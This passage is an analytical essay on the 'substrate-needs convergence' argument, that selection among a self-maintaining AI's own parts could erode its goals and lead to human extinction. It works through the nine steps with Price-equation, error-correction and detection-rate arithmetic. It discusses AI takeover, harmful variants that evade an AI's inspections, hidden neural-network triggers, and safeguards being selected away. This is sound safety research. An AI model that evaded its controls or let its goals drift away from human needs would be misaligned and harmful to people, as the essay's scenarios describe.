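The description can't contain a complete description of itself, because that would have to contain another, and so on forever. In von Neumann's solution, the machine first follows the description as instructions, then copies it without interpreting it. Cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and duplicate when they divide.

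Keeper wouldn't have to build a second Keeper, since it could replace its pumps, chips and other parts one at a time. It would still need factories, stored designs, a way to copy the designs before the storage decayed, and something to coordinate the work. It would also need mines and refineries, whereas von Neumann's machine picked its basic components from a stock around it. Von Neumann showed that his four components are sufficient for self-reproduction, but not that they are necessary. A molecule that serves as its own template might need less. But a system that has to reproduce chip plants could hardly do without stored designs and some means of carrying them out.

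He also noted that the description can include any other machine, which he called F. The system then builds a copy of both itself and F, whatever F does. F could be a printing press or a furnace.

### Shared parts, opposite goals

The theorems about control also leave the goal open. The version of the internal model principle that Baltieri and colleagues examine takes the target states as given. For Virgo and colleagues, the observer supplies the good set, and that observer might be an engineer with a specification or a biologist with a guess about an animal's evolution. In the world-model theorem the goal is an input, so the same agent could use the same model to pursue a goal today and its opposite tomorrow.

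Keeper and Burner could therefore have nearly identical control loops. Both need to find out how many books exist and where, and to predict how many there will be if the presses keep running. The loops need to differ only at the fourth step, where Keeper compares the prediction with the largest number it could achieve and Burner compares it with zero. These comparisons lead them to act very differently.

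An AI's need for a good model doesn't determine what its goal is. This holds even if the goal is spread throughout a neural network rather than being a separate setting that an engineer could find and change. Taylor argues that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs and values, and that may well be true of trained neural networks.

### The demands of upkeep

A self-maintaining machine might nevertheless have some reference values that its makers never chose. Virgo and colleagues mention schools of thought in biology that treat an organism's self-maintenance as more fundamental than any other goal an observer might attribute to it. They suggest one could formalise this by defining the good set as all states in which the system still exists. Keeper and Burner would then both have to keep their energy supply, stock of spare parts and operating temperature within certain limits. Ellen adds that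 an AI can only temporarily hold a goal that leads to its own destruction.

The need for upkeep rules out some goals. An AI that wanted a world without electricity would stop running soon after it got one, and an AI that refused to use newly mined metal would last only as long as it could recycle what it had. But most goals are compatible with staying in operation. Suppose Keeper and Burner each produce 100 units of energy a year and need 60 for upkeep. Keeper can use the other 40 to print books, and Burner can use them to burn books. If upkeep rose to 95 units, the two machines would look almost the same from outside, but they would still use the last five units for opposite purposes.

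Upkeep alone also gives an AI no reason for the growth that substrate-needs convergence predicts. An AI that keeps one hall at 22 °C, within the permitted range, doesn't meet that requirement any better by building 999 more. It might build them as a precaution or because they helped with its final goal, but then the argument depends on planning rather than on what its parts need in order to work. The exact reference values would also vary, since ordinary processors work well at room temperature while some quantum computers have to be close to absolute zero. Even AIs with the same reference values could pursue different goals, just as people all keep their bodies at about 37 °C but choose very different lives.

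None of these values protects people. Ellen's reference page *Limits to Control* defines AI safety as keeping the conditions an AI causes within the range humans need to survive. Keeper's hardware doesn't need breathable air, and much of it would corrode more slowly without oxygen. Keeper's makers would have to deliberately add human needs to the comparison step, and Ellen doubts that any controller could keep an AI's effects compatible with those needs over centuries.

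How strongly upkeep constrains an AI also depends on how its reference values relate to its final goal. Chin and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which lower-level goals serve higher-level ones. If Keeper sets the temperature range only because working computers save books, it will let a data centre overheat whenever that saves more books. But its builders might have made the cooling automatic and impossible for its planner to override, much as people can't stop their hearts by deciding to. Keeper would then sometimes protect its hardware even when that meant saving fewer books. Even with thousands of such loops, it would still use any remaining resources to save books. For hardware to become its only concern, something would have to strengthen those loops and weaken the rest of Keeper, and the most likely cause is selection among its own parts.

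## Could selection among an AI's own parts replace its goals?

The philosopher Forrest Landry thinks selection among an AI's own parts would replace the goals of any AI that maintained itself for long enough. He set out the argument in a dialogue called *No People as Pets*, which Roman Yen summarised for general readers in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*. Ellen, whom Landry mentored, then rewrote the argument with Petillo for AI safety researchers, calling it substrate-needs convergence.

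The argument doesn't require the AI to plan its own expansion. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, a 2023 podcast interview, Landry compared the process to the origin of life. The first cells had no wish to reproduce, but those that couldn't left no descendants, so every cell alive today comes from one that could. Landry expects that, whatever its makers wanted, the machinery still around after a long time will likewise be the kind that tends to keep itself going and to get better at doing so. He thinks this would hold even for systems a tenth as intelligent as people.

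On this account, the process starts long before any AI is fully autonomous. Engineers replace parts that corrode with ones that last longer, and companies automate jobs to save money. Chip makers already keep people out of clean rooms where they can, because people bring in dust and moisture. Each change makes the machines depend a little less on humans. Landry thinks the shift could take two or three human generations, slow enough that most people wouldn't notice it.

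### The nine steps

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* breaks the argument into nine steps. Petillo tries only to show that the steps are plausible, although some proponents say they can prove the conclusion.

| Step | Claim | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No system can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings | Widely accepted |
| 2 | A machine that repairs, upgrades or copies itself causes some effects it can't foresee | Widely accepted |
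| 3 | Some of its new parts will favour growth more than it intended | Disputed |
| 4 | Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals | Accepted for parts that nothing removes |
| 5 | Preserving the parts that serve the goals takes more control than any system can have | The main dispute |
| 6 | Parts and goals that favour growth gradually replace the others | Follows from steps 3 to 5 |
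| 7 | Machines and living things have incompatible physical needs | Partly disputed |
| 8 | Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things | Plausible but disputed |
| 9 | The AI eventually destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever its first goals were | Follows if the other steps hold |

Few people would dispute the first two steps. Sensors are noisy, models are incomplete, and even a superintelligence would sometimes be surprised. One critic commenting on Petillo's post agreed that small errors are nearly inevitable but denied that they must build up.

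Step 3 is about what the surprises would be like. New variants could come from a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, code the AI learns, slightly different hardware, or old parts connected in a new way. Most would be useless or harmful. A machine with trillions of parts would plausibly produce one that favoured growth now and then, but someone could still argue that such a part would never go beyond what the machine's own goals required.

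As Petillo says, step 4 is uncontroversial as a general statement about natural selection. But Keeper decides what its own factories make. If it scraps every purchasing program that orders more chips than the libraries need, then favouring growth makes a program less likely to be copied. Step 4 is reliable only for parts that Keeper fails to catch, so it depends on step 5, the claim that no system could have enough control. Defenders and critics mostly agree that step 5 is the main point in dispute.

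The case for step 7 starts from chemistry. Ellen points out in *The convergent dynamic we missed* that manufacturers must heat silicon compounds to more than 1,400 °C to make chips, and that chips work best when very cold, while human bodies need to stay close to room temperature. Yen adds that the machines could use the atoms in living things, but nothing in the living world could eat the machines. Carbon chips would be less of a poison hazard, but Yen thinks they would still compete with people for materials, much as people have outcompeted chimpanzees despite having very similar bodies.

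Different needs can be compatible, though. People already melt silicon in furnaces without making their surroundings unlivable. The two sets of needs clash when the furnaces, mines and power stations cover most of the planet, so the danger in step 7 depends on how much growth occurs in step 6. A defender of the argument also conceded, in the discussion of Petillo's summary, that it would apply little or not at all if companies bred living creatures to do an AI's work.

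### Why one machine counts as a population

Selection could act on Keeper's parts even if Keeper were a singleton, meaning a single agent or coordinated order with no serious rival. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* argues that a singleton would still consist of a changing population of parts, which make one another's replacements. These parts store different things and work differently, so some will be better than others at keeping the hardware that contains them in existence.

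Ellen also doubts that the distinction between one agent and several means much for machines. People have bodies with clear edges and exchange information slowly, by speaking or typing, whereas machines could swap components and copy large amounts of data between sites almost instantly. Petillo likewise says that the argument doesn't depend on whether there is one AI or many, or on how strict the hierarchy is.

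Ellen uses "code" more broadly than programmers, who usually mean software, to refer to any stable arrangement inside the machine that can affect the world and so affect its own future. This includes programs, circuits, sensors, motors and the learned settings of neural networks. In an animal, DNA stays stable while most of the molecules around it move about and react, but nearly everything in hardware stays where it is and so could be passed on.

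A fully autonomous AI uses hardware to make hardware, with no people in between. A robot arm that is slightly out of line might build other arms with the same fault. If those arms happened to last longer, the fault could spread through Keeper's factories even though it appeared in no design. Ellen calls this implicit learning, in contrast to explicit learning, in which an AI computes new code from its data. Keeper could look up what it had computed, but it might have no record of the fault.

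A piece of code can succeed by resisting damage, by helping the hardware around it survive, or by getting copied elsewhere. Software can spread to existing machines, so new ones don't have to be built first. It also doesn't depend on lucky accidents for new variants, because an AI's learning constantly produces them, and many already do something useful. For these reasons, Ellen rejects the common view that evolution is always slow and stupid.

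### Parts that help the machine

Ellen uses the parasite *Toxoplasma* to show how a small part might redirect a much larger system. The parasite makes an infected rat lose its fear of the smell of cat urine. A cat then eats the rat, and the parasite reaches its next host. The rat is far more capable than the parasite but doesn't track it down.

Ellen thinks this comparison has a crucial flaw, because the variants that spread through an AI need not harm it. They might be more like the bacteria that help people digest food, in which case the AI's defences would have no obvious damage to respond to. Ellen suggests that, in evolutionary terms, the parasites would be the humans who held the AI back for their own benefit. Their safeguards would resemble a faulty immune system that killed healthy gut bacteria, and selection would tend to remove those safeguards.

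Suppose one of Keeper's purchasing programs orders 2 per cent more spare chips than the plan requires. Its data centre has fewer failures than the others, so Keeper installs the program everywhere. The extra chips need electricity, which favours programs that are good at finding sites for power stations. Every change looks like an improvement, but a few centuries later Keeper might be spending much more on chips and power and much less on books.

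This is the most persuasive part of the case, because it doesn't require Keeper to overlook anything that looks like a fault. But if the extra chips cause more books to be lost than saved, Keeper has a reason to cut the order even if the data centres are running well. Selection could replace Keeper's goal only if the losses were hard to see or trace, perhaps because millions of programs each wasted a little.

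Safeguards that people imposed on an unwilling machine would be much weaker than a goal of the machine's own. Both the machine's planning and the selection among its parts might work against the safeguards. If Keeper itself wanted the safeguards, its planning would at least support them.

### The arithmetic

Selection needs three conditions. The members of a population must differ (variation), the differences must last or be passed on (retention), and some variants must survive or be copied more often than others (differential success). Ellen notes that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks uses the same conditions to argue that competition would favour selfish AIs. Ellen applies them to the parts of a single AI.

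The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, gives the result of such a process:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z measures some trait of each member, and z̄ is its average across the population. Each member leaves w successors, and the average number is w̄. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. Δz is the difference between a member's trait and the average trait of its successors, and E means an average over all members. The change in the average trait is the effect of some members leaving more successors than others, plus the effect of successors differing from their originals.

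Let z be 1 for a purchasing program that favours growth and 0 for an ordinary one, so z̄ is the share of programs that favour growth. Suppose this share starts at 1 per cent, and each program that favours growth leaves 1.03 copies for every copy an ordinary program leaves. The covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.000297, and w̄ is 1.0003. If all copies are exact, the second term is zero, and the share rises from 1 per cent to about 1.03 per cent in one generation.

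The ratio of growth-favouring to ordinary programs starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.03 each generation. The two kinds are equally common after t generations, where 1.03^t = 99. This gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.03, which is about 155.5. The growth-favouring programs therefore pass half of the total in generation 156, and they reach 99 per cent after about 311 generations.

How rare a program is at the start matters less than the size of its advantage. Starting as one in a billion, it would take about 700 generations to make up half the population. An advantage of only 0.3 per cent would stretch the original 156 generations to more than 1,500.

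The second term shows what correction could do. If Keeper restored 3 in every 100 copies of the growth-favouring programs to the standard design each generation, their ratio to the others would be multiplied by 1.03 × 0.97, or 0.9991, each time, and they would slowly die out. The equation holds for any population, so we can't use it to tell whether Keeper would find those three copies. But it shows that a variant with a steady advantage won't take over if the correction against it is slightly stronger.

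### Advantages that change

The 3 per cent figure comes from Yudkowsky, who used it in 2007 to show how slow evolution is. He calculated that a gene with this advantage would take an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Such a mutation would have only a 6 per cent chance of spreading, because new variants usually die out through bad luck while they are still rare.

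Ellen rejects the constant 3 per cent because an advantage depends on circumstances. One copy of the sickle-cell gene helps protect a person against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease, so the gene was a great advantage in places with malaria and is a disadvantage in an American city without it. What a piece of code does also depends on the code around it. A variant that is slightly harmful in most years might be the only one to survive a rare drought.

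The arithmetic supports Ellen on this. A variant that loses 3 per cent to its rivals in each of 99 generations becomes about a twentieth as common, relative to them, as it was at the start. If a disaster then destroys 99 per cent of the rivals and spares the variant, it becomes nearly five times as common, relative to them, as it was at the start. An average over the first 99 generations would have shown only the 3 per cent loss.

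But changing advantages can also slow selection. A variant that gains 3 per cent in one generation and loses 3 per cent in the next ends up slightly below where it started. If no variant has a stable advantage, it is harder to be sure that those favouring growth will win. Different variants might do well at different times and all leave more hardware behind, but this needs evidence, since a shortage of copper or a dust storm might favour parts that used less of everything.

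Ellen also argues that anyone who denies that evolution would occur must assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever has an advantage. This is a good reason to expect some selection inside a long-running AI, but it doesn't show that the selection would be strong or that it would push towards growth.

### How long it would take

Ellen says that selection in a fully autonomous AI would lead to human extinction in "at most hundreds of years". Landry estimates less than 500 years. On The Jim Rutt Show, he put the risk over the next thousand years at at least 99.99 per cent, including the danger from instrumental convergence.

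Life needed at least 3.4 billion years to produce a species that could wipe out humanity, so 500 years would be nearly seven million times faster. Ellen gives four reasons to expect a great speed-up:

- The AI starts with abilities that people built into it or that it learned from human data, including abilities that could kill on a large scale.
- Software spreads in milliseconds, whereas ideas take hours to pass between people.
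- Factories can make new hardware in weeks, while people take decades to grow up.
- The Earth is far from ideal for machines, so they would change it in larger steps than people have.

These are sensible reasons to think that machines would evolve much faster than animals, but none of them gives a rate. Ellen reports lacking the expertise to calculate one, and says that Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg meant to work through it at a workshop but got distracted by other discussions. Some of the reasons also apply to corrections, because Keeper could send one out as quickly as a faulty program could spread.

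The outcome in the earlier example depends heavily on the missing numbers. With a 3 per cent advantage and a new generation every week, growth-favouring programs would go from 1 per cent to half of the total in three years. With an advantage of 0.03 per cent and a new generation every five years, they would need more than 75,000 years. With enough correction, they would never reach half. One commenter on Ellen's post guessed, also without a calculation, that the pressure would be so weak, and superintelligent AIs so good at limiting errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the Sun died.

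Ellen's only numerical support is a trend in energy use. According to *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, the energy that technology uses has closely followed an exponential curve for about 1,000 years. If that continued, in less than 400 years waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead.

People now use about 20 trillion watts. By a rough calculation, keeping the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead, about 327 °C, would take around 110,000 times as much power, if the atmosphere went on trapping the same share of heat. Energy use would have to grow by about 2.9 per cent a year to reach that level in 400 years. But if it had grown at that rate for the past 1,000 years, all of humanity would have started with about 8 watts, roughly enough for one LED bulb.

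The real average must have been much lower. Even if 300 million people each used only 100 watts a thousand years ago, energy use has grown by an average of about 0.65 per cent a year since then. At that rate, lead would melt in about 1,800 years. Energy use has grown much faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it, so no single exponential curve fits the whole period.

People would die long before the lead melted. Warming the surface by 10 °C would take only about 900 times today's energy use. Growth of 2.9 per cent a year would reach that level in less than 240 years, so unlimited growth in energy use on Earth would be deadly within centuries. But the extrapolation assumes that growth will continue, which is what the argument from selection is supposed to establish. Ellen presents the extrapolation as a prediction about technology of any kind, so it can't show how fast selection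 would work inside an AI. Chips would also fail well before lead melted, so parts that heated the planet that far would destroy themselves.

### Objections and replies

Several commenters on Ellen's post couldn't see how a single AI could evolve, since it would have no competitors and face no threats. Ellen replied by asking what a single superintelligence would have to include. It would need power supplies and equipment for replacing its parts, all of which vary and wear out. This is a good answer to the claim that Keeper has no population. But parts such as pumps don't reproduce themselves. Keeper's factories make them from stored designs, in numbers that Keeper chooses, so a pump that was "fitter" by some other standard could become more common only by influencing those choices or bypassing them.

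Human cells fit the argument more closely because they copy themselves. Petillo compares growth-oriented parts to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that become cancerous, but some resist it and kill the person. Petillo leaves open whether a superintelligence would control such parts better than the immune system controls cancer, because it is intelligent, or worse, because it is larger and more complex and growth-oriented parts might make it stronger.

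Another objection is that computers already copy files perfectly, so an AI could store many copies of its goal and compare them. One commenter suggested also making the AI's core unchangeable while the tools it controlled continued to adapt. Ellen accepts that comparison with a stored copy can fix a flipped bit, but many of the changes that worry Ellen are not copying errors. An AI has to learn new code to cope with a changing world, its hardware varies, and an unchanged program can have new effects when something around it changes.

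Exact copying removes one source of variation, but it also improves retention, so it would preserve a harmful program that the AI has learned as faithfully as a useful one. The dispute over step 5 is partly about whether the AI could recognise the harmful one.

Commenters suggested that an AI might live apart from humans, keeping its core in orbit or putting most of its industry on uninhabited planets. Ellen dismisses cases in which the AI and humans never interact, and says it is unsound to assume that an AI built on Earth would stop using the Earth's resources. According to Yen's summary, Landry argues that people could survive only behind a barrier between organic life and the machines, which the machines would have to maintain perfectly forever, because even a pinhole would let through a machine "species" that could multiply until it had consumed everything alive.

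The pinhole argument assumes that nobody would fight the intruder. If Keeper still wanted to protect the Earth, a small stray colony would face all of Keeper's industry. The barrier would be in much greater danger if Keeper itself had changed, but then the hole would be a result of the change, not its cause.

Yen also says that the machines would have no reason to maintain a barrier, because people could offer them no useful labour, ideas or help with reproduction. A commenter called Linda pointed out that this restates the ordinary alignment problem, since an AI that cared about people wouldn't need anything in return. Landry replied that alignment ultimately depends on a shared metabolism, meaning similar ways of getting and using energy, and that the goals of beings without one must drift apart. This claim seems much too strong. Keeper values books even though it shares no metabolism with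 them and gets nothing from them in return, so Landry needs selection to explain why it would stop valuing them.

Human societies also consist of many parts that wear out and get replaced, and nobody controls them fully, so the argument might seem to prove that they are doomed too. Petillo answers that people depend on the living world. Societies that ruin their surroundings suffer for it, which pushes people to be more careful. An AI made of hardware would lack that pressure.

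That may explain why people would preserve their environment, but not how they would keep their values. One of Ellen's critics thought that, without more powerful technology, cultures that put reproduction above everything else would dominate human society within a few thousand generations, even if people today didn't want this. Ellen largely agreed, but the two differed over whether a very capable planner could stop such unplanned selection. The critic was more optimistic about superintelligent AIs because they would be much better at predicting these changes.

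Another worry is that the argument proves too much, because if selection eventually removes a concern for people, it should also remove a concern for books or anything else. The commenter who raised this asked whether survival was the only preference that could last. Ellen comes close to accepting this, arguing that a goal disappears if the code behind it fails to maintain itself among the other variants. In Petillo's version, parts that meet their own needs as efficiently as possible outcompete parts that don't.

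But selection works against a goal only if the goal makes its carriers less likely to survive or be copied. A preference for books could last indefinitely if it only affected the choice between two equally good factory sites. It could also last if Keeper's factories copied the parts that saved the most books, because parts would then have to serve the goal to be copied. Survival would be the only stable goal if parts could get themselves copied without saving books and Keeper could not stop them.

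## Can error correction hold that selection back?

Keeper would want to stop parts that got themselves copied without saving books. Step five of Landry and Ellen's argument, in Petillo's strict wording, is that stopping them takes more control than any system can have. In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one commenter thought the step assumed an incompetent superintelligence that had set aside too little of its processing for monitoring. Petillo replied that allocating resources better won't help if the task is impossible. The case against step five starts with protecting stored data, which computers already do with few extra resources.

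### Copies and votes

Suppose each bit in the description of Keeper's goal has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between one check and the next. If Keeper stores three copies, it can compare them at every check, accept the value that at least two share, and rewrite the odd one out. The vote goes wrong only if two or more copies of the same bit flip before the same check. If p is the chance of a single flip, the chance of a wrong vote is

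3p²(1 − p) + p³

which is about 3 in a trillion. More copies reduce it much further. The last column of the table assumes a description a billion bits long, which Keeper checks every day for 500 years.

| Copies | Chance of error per bit per check | Expected errors in 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | About 180 million |
| 3 | 3 in a trillion | About 550 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 quadrillion | 0.002 |
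| 7 | 1 in 29 sextillion | 0.000000006 |

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) relies on this kind of protection to argue that advanced AI could make some goals last for an extremely long time. Writing improved civilisation's memory, but a text can hold only so much. With advanced AI, people could store entire minds, either emulations of human brains or newly designed ones, and ask them about situations that nobody had foreseen. Such minds could preserve a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a religion, or the wishes of a particular group. Digital error correction would make it extremely unlikely that the stored minds became corrupted.

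A preserved mind could also judge cases that a preserved text doesn't settle. If Keeper had to decide whether the novel-printing device counted as a billion books or none, it could run a stored copy of its original self, explain the device, record the answer and then delete that copy. The next question would go to a fresh copy from the same file, so the judge would never change. Forethought expects such minds' judgements to be mostly unambiguous.

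This arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently. If a solar storm or a design flaw had a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping most copies of a bit at once, adding copies could never bring the error rate below one in a billion. Keeper would have to store its copies in different places and on different kinds of hardware.

The equipment that does the voting can also fail. Suppose Keeper has many thousands of copies of a bit, and each day a device replaces every copy by reading three old ones at random and writing down the majority value. The device makes a mistake 1 time in 100. If a share p of the copies is wrong today, the share that will be wrong tomorrow is

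0.01 + 0.98 × (3p² − 2p³)

If all the copies start out correct, the share of wrong copies rises to about 1.03 per cent and stays there. But if the device makes a mistake more than one time in six, that share drifts towards a half and the information is lost.

Anders Sandberg, the researcher who had meant to help Landry calculate a rate of evolution, thinks AI might cross a similar threshold. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, he said that processes with a low enough error rate can be combined into one that is much more reliable. He expected AI to go through a transition of this kind, after which redundancy could make reliability "go up enormously".

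### Errors that a stored copy doesn't reveal

Ellen accepts that error correction works for bits. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* argues that errors get harder to define as the thing being checked gets larger. Even an unchanging program can produce a harmful output. A filter could look for bad words such as "kill", but "kill bill" could be the title of a film, a plan to block legislation, or a plan to murder someone called Bill. Whether the word is an error depends on its context, and there are too many contexts to list.

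A program that learns is even harder to check. Someone can alter a neural network slightly so that it behaves well for weeks and then does something harmful when it receives a particular input. Ellen says that finding such a hidden function can be computationally intractable. In a fully autonomous AI, errors could also arise from how mines, refineries, power stations and data centres interact, without any single part being faulty.

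Hidden triggers are a real problem when an adversary plants them, but selection can't plan ahead as an adversary can. A function that has never been triggered hasn't yet done anything that would make it more likely to be copied. A dormant function could still spread by accident alongside something useful, or because it helped during a rare event in the past, but selection can't favour it for what it will do later.

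Ellen also argues that the controller would need a controller of its own. To keep up with Keeper, it would have to run on similar hardware and keep learning, so it would become a fully autonomous AI, or part of one. Its controller would then need one too, and so on without end. In the voting example, imperfect devices correct one another without anything above them, so this regress isn't inevitable. But those devices only had to agree on the value of a single bit. If most of Keeper's controllers had learned the same mistaken idea of what helps books, they would outvote any that were right.

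The stored judge avoids part of this problem because it forgets everything after each question. But it has to rely on what the present Keeper tells it. After 400 years it might need a long education before it could understand a proposal for a new chip plant, and whatever had changed in Keeper could also have changed the lessons. Keeper could have several separate systems teach different copies of the judge and check whether the copies agreed, though this would help only if the teachers had not all gone wrong in the same way.

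Hardware faults that appear in no design, like those of the misaligned robot arms, need a different remedy. Suppose each arm builds the next one with a random misalignment of about 0.1 mm. If every arm takes its measurements from the arm that built it, the errors add up to about 1 mm after 100 generations. If Keeper checks every arm against a fixed gauge, the misalignment stays at about 0.1 mm. The gauge would wear out too, but Keeper could make another from a stored number, since the metre is defined by the speed of light. Keeper could thus turn some hardware errors into the kind that voting can fix. But Keeper would still miss differences it had never thought to measure, and Ellen argues that most physical variation would be of that kind.

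Not all of that variation matters, however. A flaw that stays in one arm disappears when the arm wears out. Keeper has to worry about flaws that spread, but as a flaw spreads, Keeper has more chances to find it.

### Spread against removal

A commenter on Ellen's earlier essay *The Control Problem* described error correction as a narrower form of selection, and asked whether it could counteract selection for harmful behaviour. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, makes this question more precise.

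Suppose harmful variants arise inside Keeper at a rate of m a day. Each one makes s copies of itself a day on average, and Keeper finds and removes a fraction d of them each day. If N is the number of harmful variants at a given time, the daily change in N is

m + sN − dN

If d is greater than s, the number of variants levels off at m/(d − s), where removals equal arrivals plus copies. With m = 10, s = 0.05 and d = 0.10, that is 200. On a typical day, 10 new variants arise, the existing 200 make 10 copies, and Keeper removes 20. If d is less than s, the number grows without limit.

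In this example, Keeper misses 90 per cent of the harmful variants each day and still contains them. It takes an average of 10 days to find each one, but a variant takes an average of 20 days to copy itself, so most are removed before they reproduce. Step five therefore doesn't follow from the fact that control is always incomplete, which hardly anyone disputes. Defenders of step five have to show that some harmful variants would spread faster than any system could remove them.

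However, a Keeper that was only just in control could lose it after a small drop in the quality of its inspections. If d fell from 0.10 to 0.06, the number of harmful variants would settle at 1,000, and at 0.051 it would settle at 10,000. If d fell to 0.04, the 200 harmful variants would grow to about 620 after a month and about 44,000 after a year, and keep growing. Even a steady 200 would be too many if any one of them could do irreversible damage.

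Ellen says that losses multiply across the control loop, because Keeper can fail to detect a harmful effect, model it badly, or go wrong at any of the later steps. If each of the five steps dealt properly with 99 per cent of harmful effects, about 5 per cent would get through the whole loop. The loop runs repeatedly, however, and if the failures were random, only about 0.24 per cent would get through two runs and 0.01 per cent three. But if the same 5 per cent escaped every time, further runs would not catch any more of them. The model leaves out this possibility, since it gives every harmful variant an equal chance of removal.

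### Variants that are hard to find

In reality, Keeper would find some variants more easily than others, and the ones it missed would leave more copies. Ellen expects selection to favour harmful functions that the AI's built-in checks don't detect, much as small viruses escape the immune system more often than large ones.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the new variants in the model is hard to find, so that Keeper removes only 4 per cent of this kind each day. With 10 new variants a day, a hard-to-find one appears about every 1,000 days. Four in five of these die out by chance while still rare, so one takes hold about every 14 years. It then grows by about 1 per cent a day and reaches a million copies in less than four years. Meanwhile, the number of ordinary variants stays near 200, so Keeper's inspections could seem to be working as well as ever.

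A second type of inspection would help a great deal if it caught variants that the first missed. If only one in 10,000 of the variants that escaped the first also escaped the second, Keeper could expect about 137,000 years to pass before one took hold. If both inspections looked for the same signs, the expected time would still be 14 years.

Keeper could also avoid having to recognise harmful programs by keeping a list of approved programs and refusing to run anything that differed from them by even a single bit. A harmful program could then run only if it was approved, like the purchasing program that ordered 2 per cent too many chips but seemed to be an improvement. Keeper could test such a program by installing it in half its data centres and comparing how many books each half saved.

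Very small losses might not show up in a trial of this kind. A thousand changes that each lose 0.01 per cent of the books could all pass, although together they would lose nearly 10 per cent. But Keeper could also test the changes together, by running some data centres with all the changes it had adopted that century and others with none of them. Losses caused by selection would then go undetected only if they were too small to notice even when added together, or took too long to appear in any trial.

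A commenter on Ellen's post suggested that an aligned AI that expected its values to drift could arrange to destroy itself on a fixed date, after people had the means to create a fresh version. Someone in the discussion of Petillo's summary similarly compared the AI to a villager who learns that a werewolf bite will make him kill everyone he cares about, and who might kill himself first. In the model, a hidden variant that grew by 1 per cent a day would have fewer than 40 copies on average after a year, so an annual restart from a clean version would keep it rare. A restart would not remove a variant already in the stored version or the hardware.

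A defender of the argument objected that the AI might conclude that lasting alignment with people was impossible and pursue something else. An AI with other goals might do that, but learning that it will probably fail later doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to stop caring now.

Copying errors impose a further limit, which the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 while studying how the first self-copying molecules could have kept their information. Suppose a sequence has L units, each with a chance u of being miscopied, and leaves σ (sigma) times as many copies as its faulty versions do. Selection can maintain it only if

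σ × (1 − u)^L > 1

or, when u is small, if L is less than about ln σ / u. Beyond this error threshold, new faults appear faster than selection can remove them, and the original sequence disappears even though it is the best at getting copied.

With a 3 per cent advantage and an error rate of one in a million, selection could maintain a program of up to about 30,000 bits (less than 4 kilobytes). Three-copy voting would raise the limit to about 10 billion bits. Keeper could protect only approved programs in this way, so that long unapproved ones degraded. Unapproved programs could get round this by carrying their own error correction or by attaching themselves to something approved.

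The threshold is less favourable to Keeper's goal. If a concern for books gave a program no advantage in getting copied, σ would be 1 and ln σ would be 0, so selection could not maintain that concern, however short the code. Copying errors would gradually wear it away even if selection did not work against it. The goal would last only if Keeper compared its parts with a reference, or if its factories rewarded parts that saved books, which is why so much of the dispute depends on error correction.

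### Control in a chaotic world

Petillo's case for step five focuses on prediction. The atoms in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so a simple law gives the pressure. Three bodies that orbit one another are easy to simulate, but tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the simulated paths bear no relation to the real ones. Petillo asks whether the world is more like the gas or the three bodies. If it is like the three bodies, a superintelligence could have an excellent model of the world and still be unable to foresee the effects of its actions.

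This is a real limit. If an error of 1 mm doubled every day, it would exceed 1,000 km after 30 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would give Keeper only 10 more days. Ellen adds that noise too small for any sensor to detect could grow in the same way, and that Keeper can't calculate what it will learn from events that haven't happened yet.

But an AI can often control something that it can't predict far ahead. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable orbit under the gravity of the Sun and the Earth, so small errors in its path grow. Engineers measure where it is and fire its thrusters every few weeks to push it back, so they don't need to know where it would drift in ten years.

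The data-rate theorem in control theory sets a minimum on the information this takes. A controller can stabilise a simple linear system whose error doubles every day only if it receives more than one bit a day about that error. A million independent errors like this would require more than a million bits a day, which is about what a short phone call uses. A theorem like this could support step five if someone showed that keeping Keeper's goals required more information than its sensors could supply. Ellen believes it would, because the number of possible interactions grows far faster than the number of parts. Engineers often reduce the number of interactions by dividing a system into modules that affect each other only through a few channels, and Keeper could do the same to itself.

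Frequent correction works only when the controller can detect the error, knows which direction is better, and can act before the damage is permanent. A telescope's path meets these conditions, but the state of a forest or a society often doesn't. A defender of the argument said that failures happen where nobody thought to look, and gave the example of the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight even though two earlier crashes had led to closer supervision. This is a good reason to think Keeper could have a disaster. It is weaker evidence for step five, because people usually check for the same fault after such an accident, and it becomes less common.

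Chaos would also hinder selection, because a variant with completely unpredictable effects would have no lasting advantage. If its effects were regular enough to give it one, Keeper could in principle notice the same regularity. Ellen would answer that selection works without prediction, by retaining what has worked. But Keeper can also work without prediction, by counting books and scrapping the parts that lost them.

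### What the impossibility results rule out

Landry also appeals to theorems about computation, particularly Rice's theorem. Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

A version of the proof shows why. Suppose Keeper had a perfect checker that could tell whether any program would ever order the burning of a library. Keeper could take any program P and write a new program that runs P in isolation, then orders a library burned if P finishes. By running the checker on the new program, Keeper could find out whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P, so the perfect checker can't exist.

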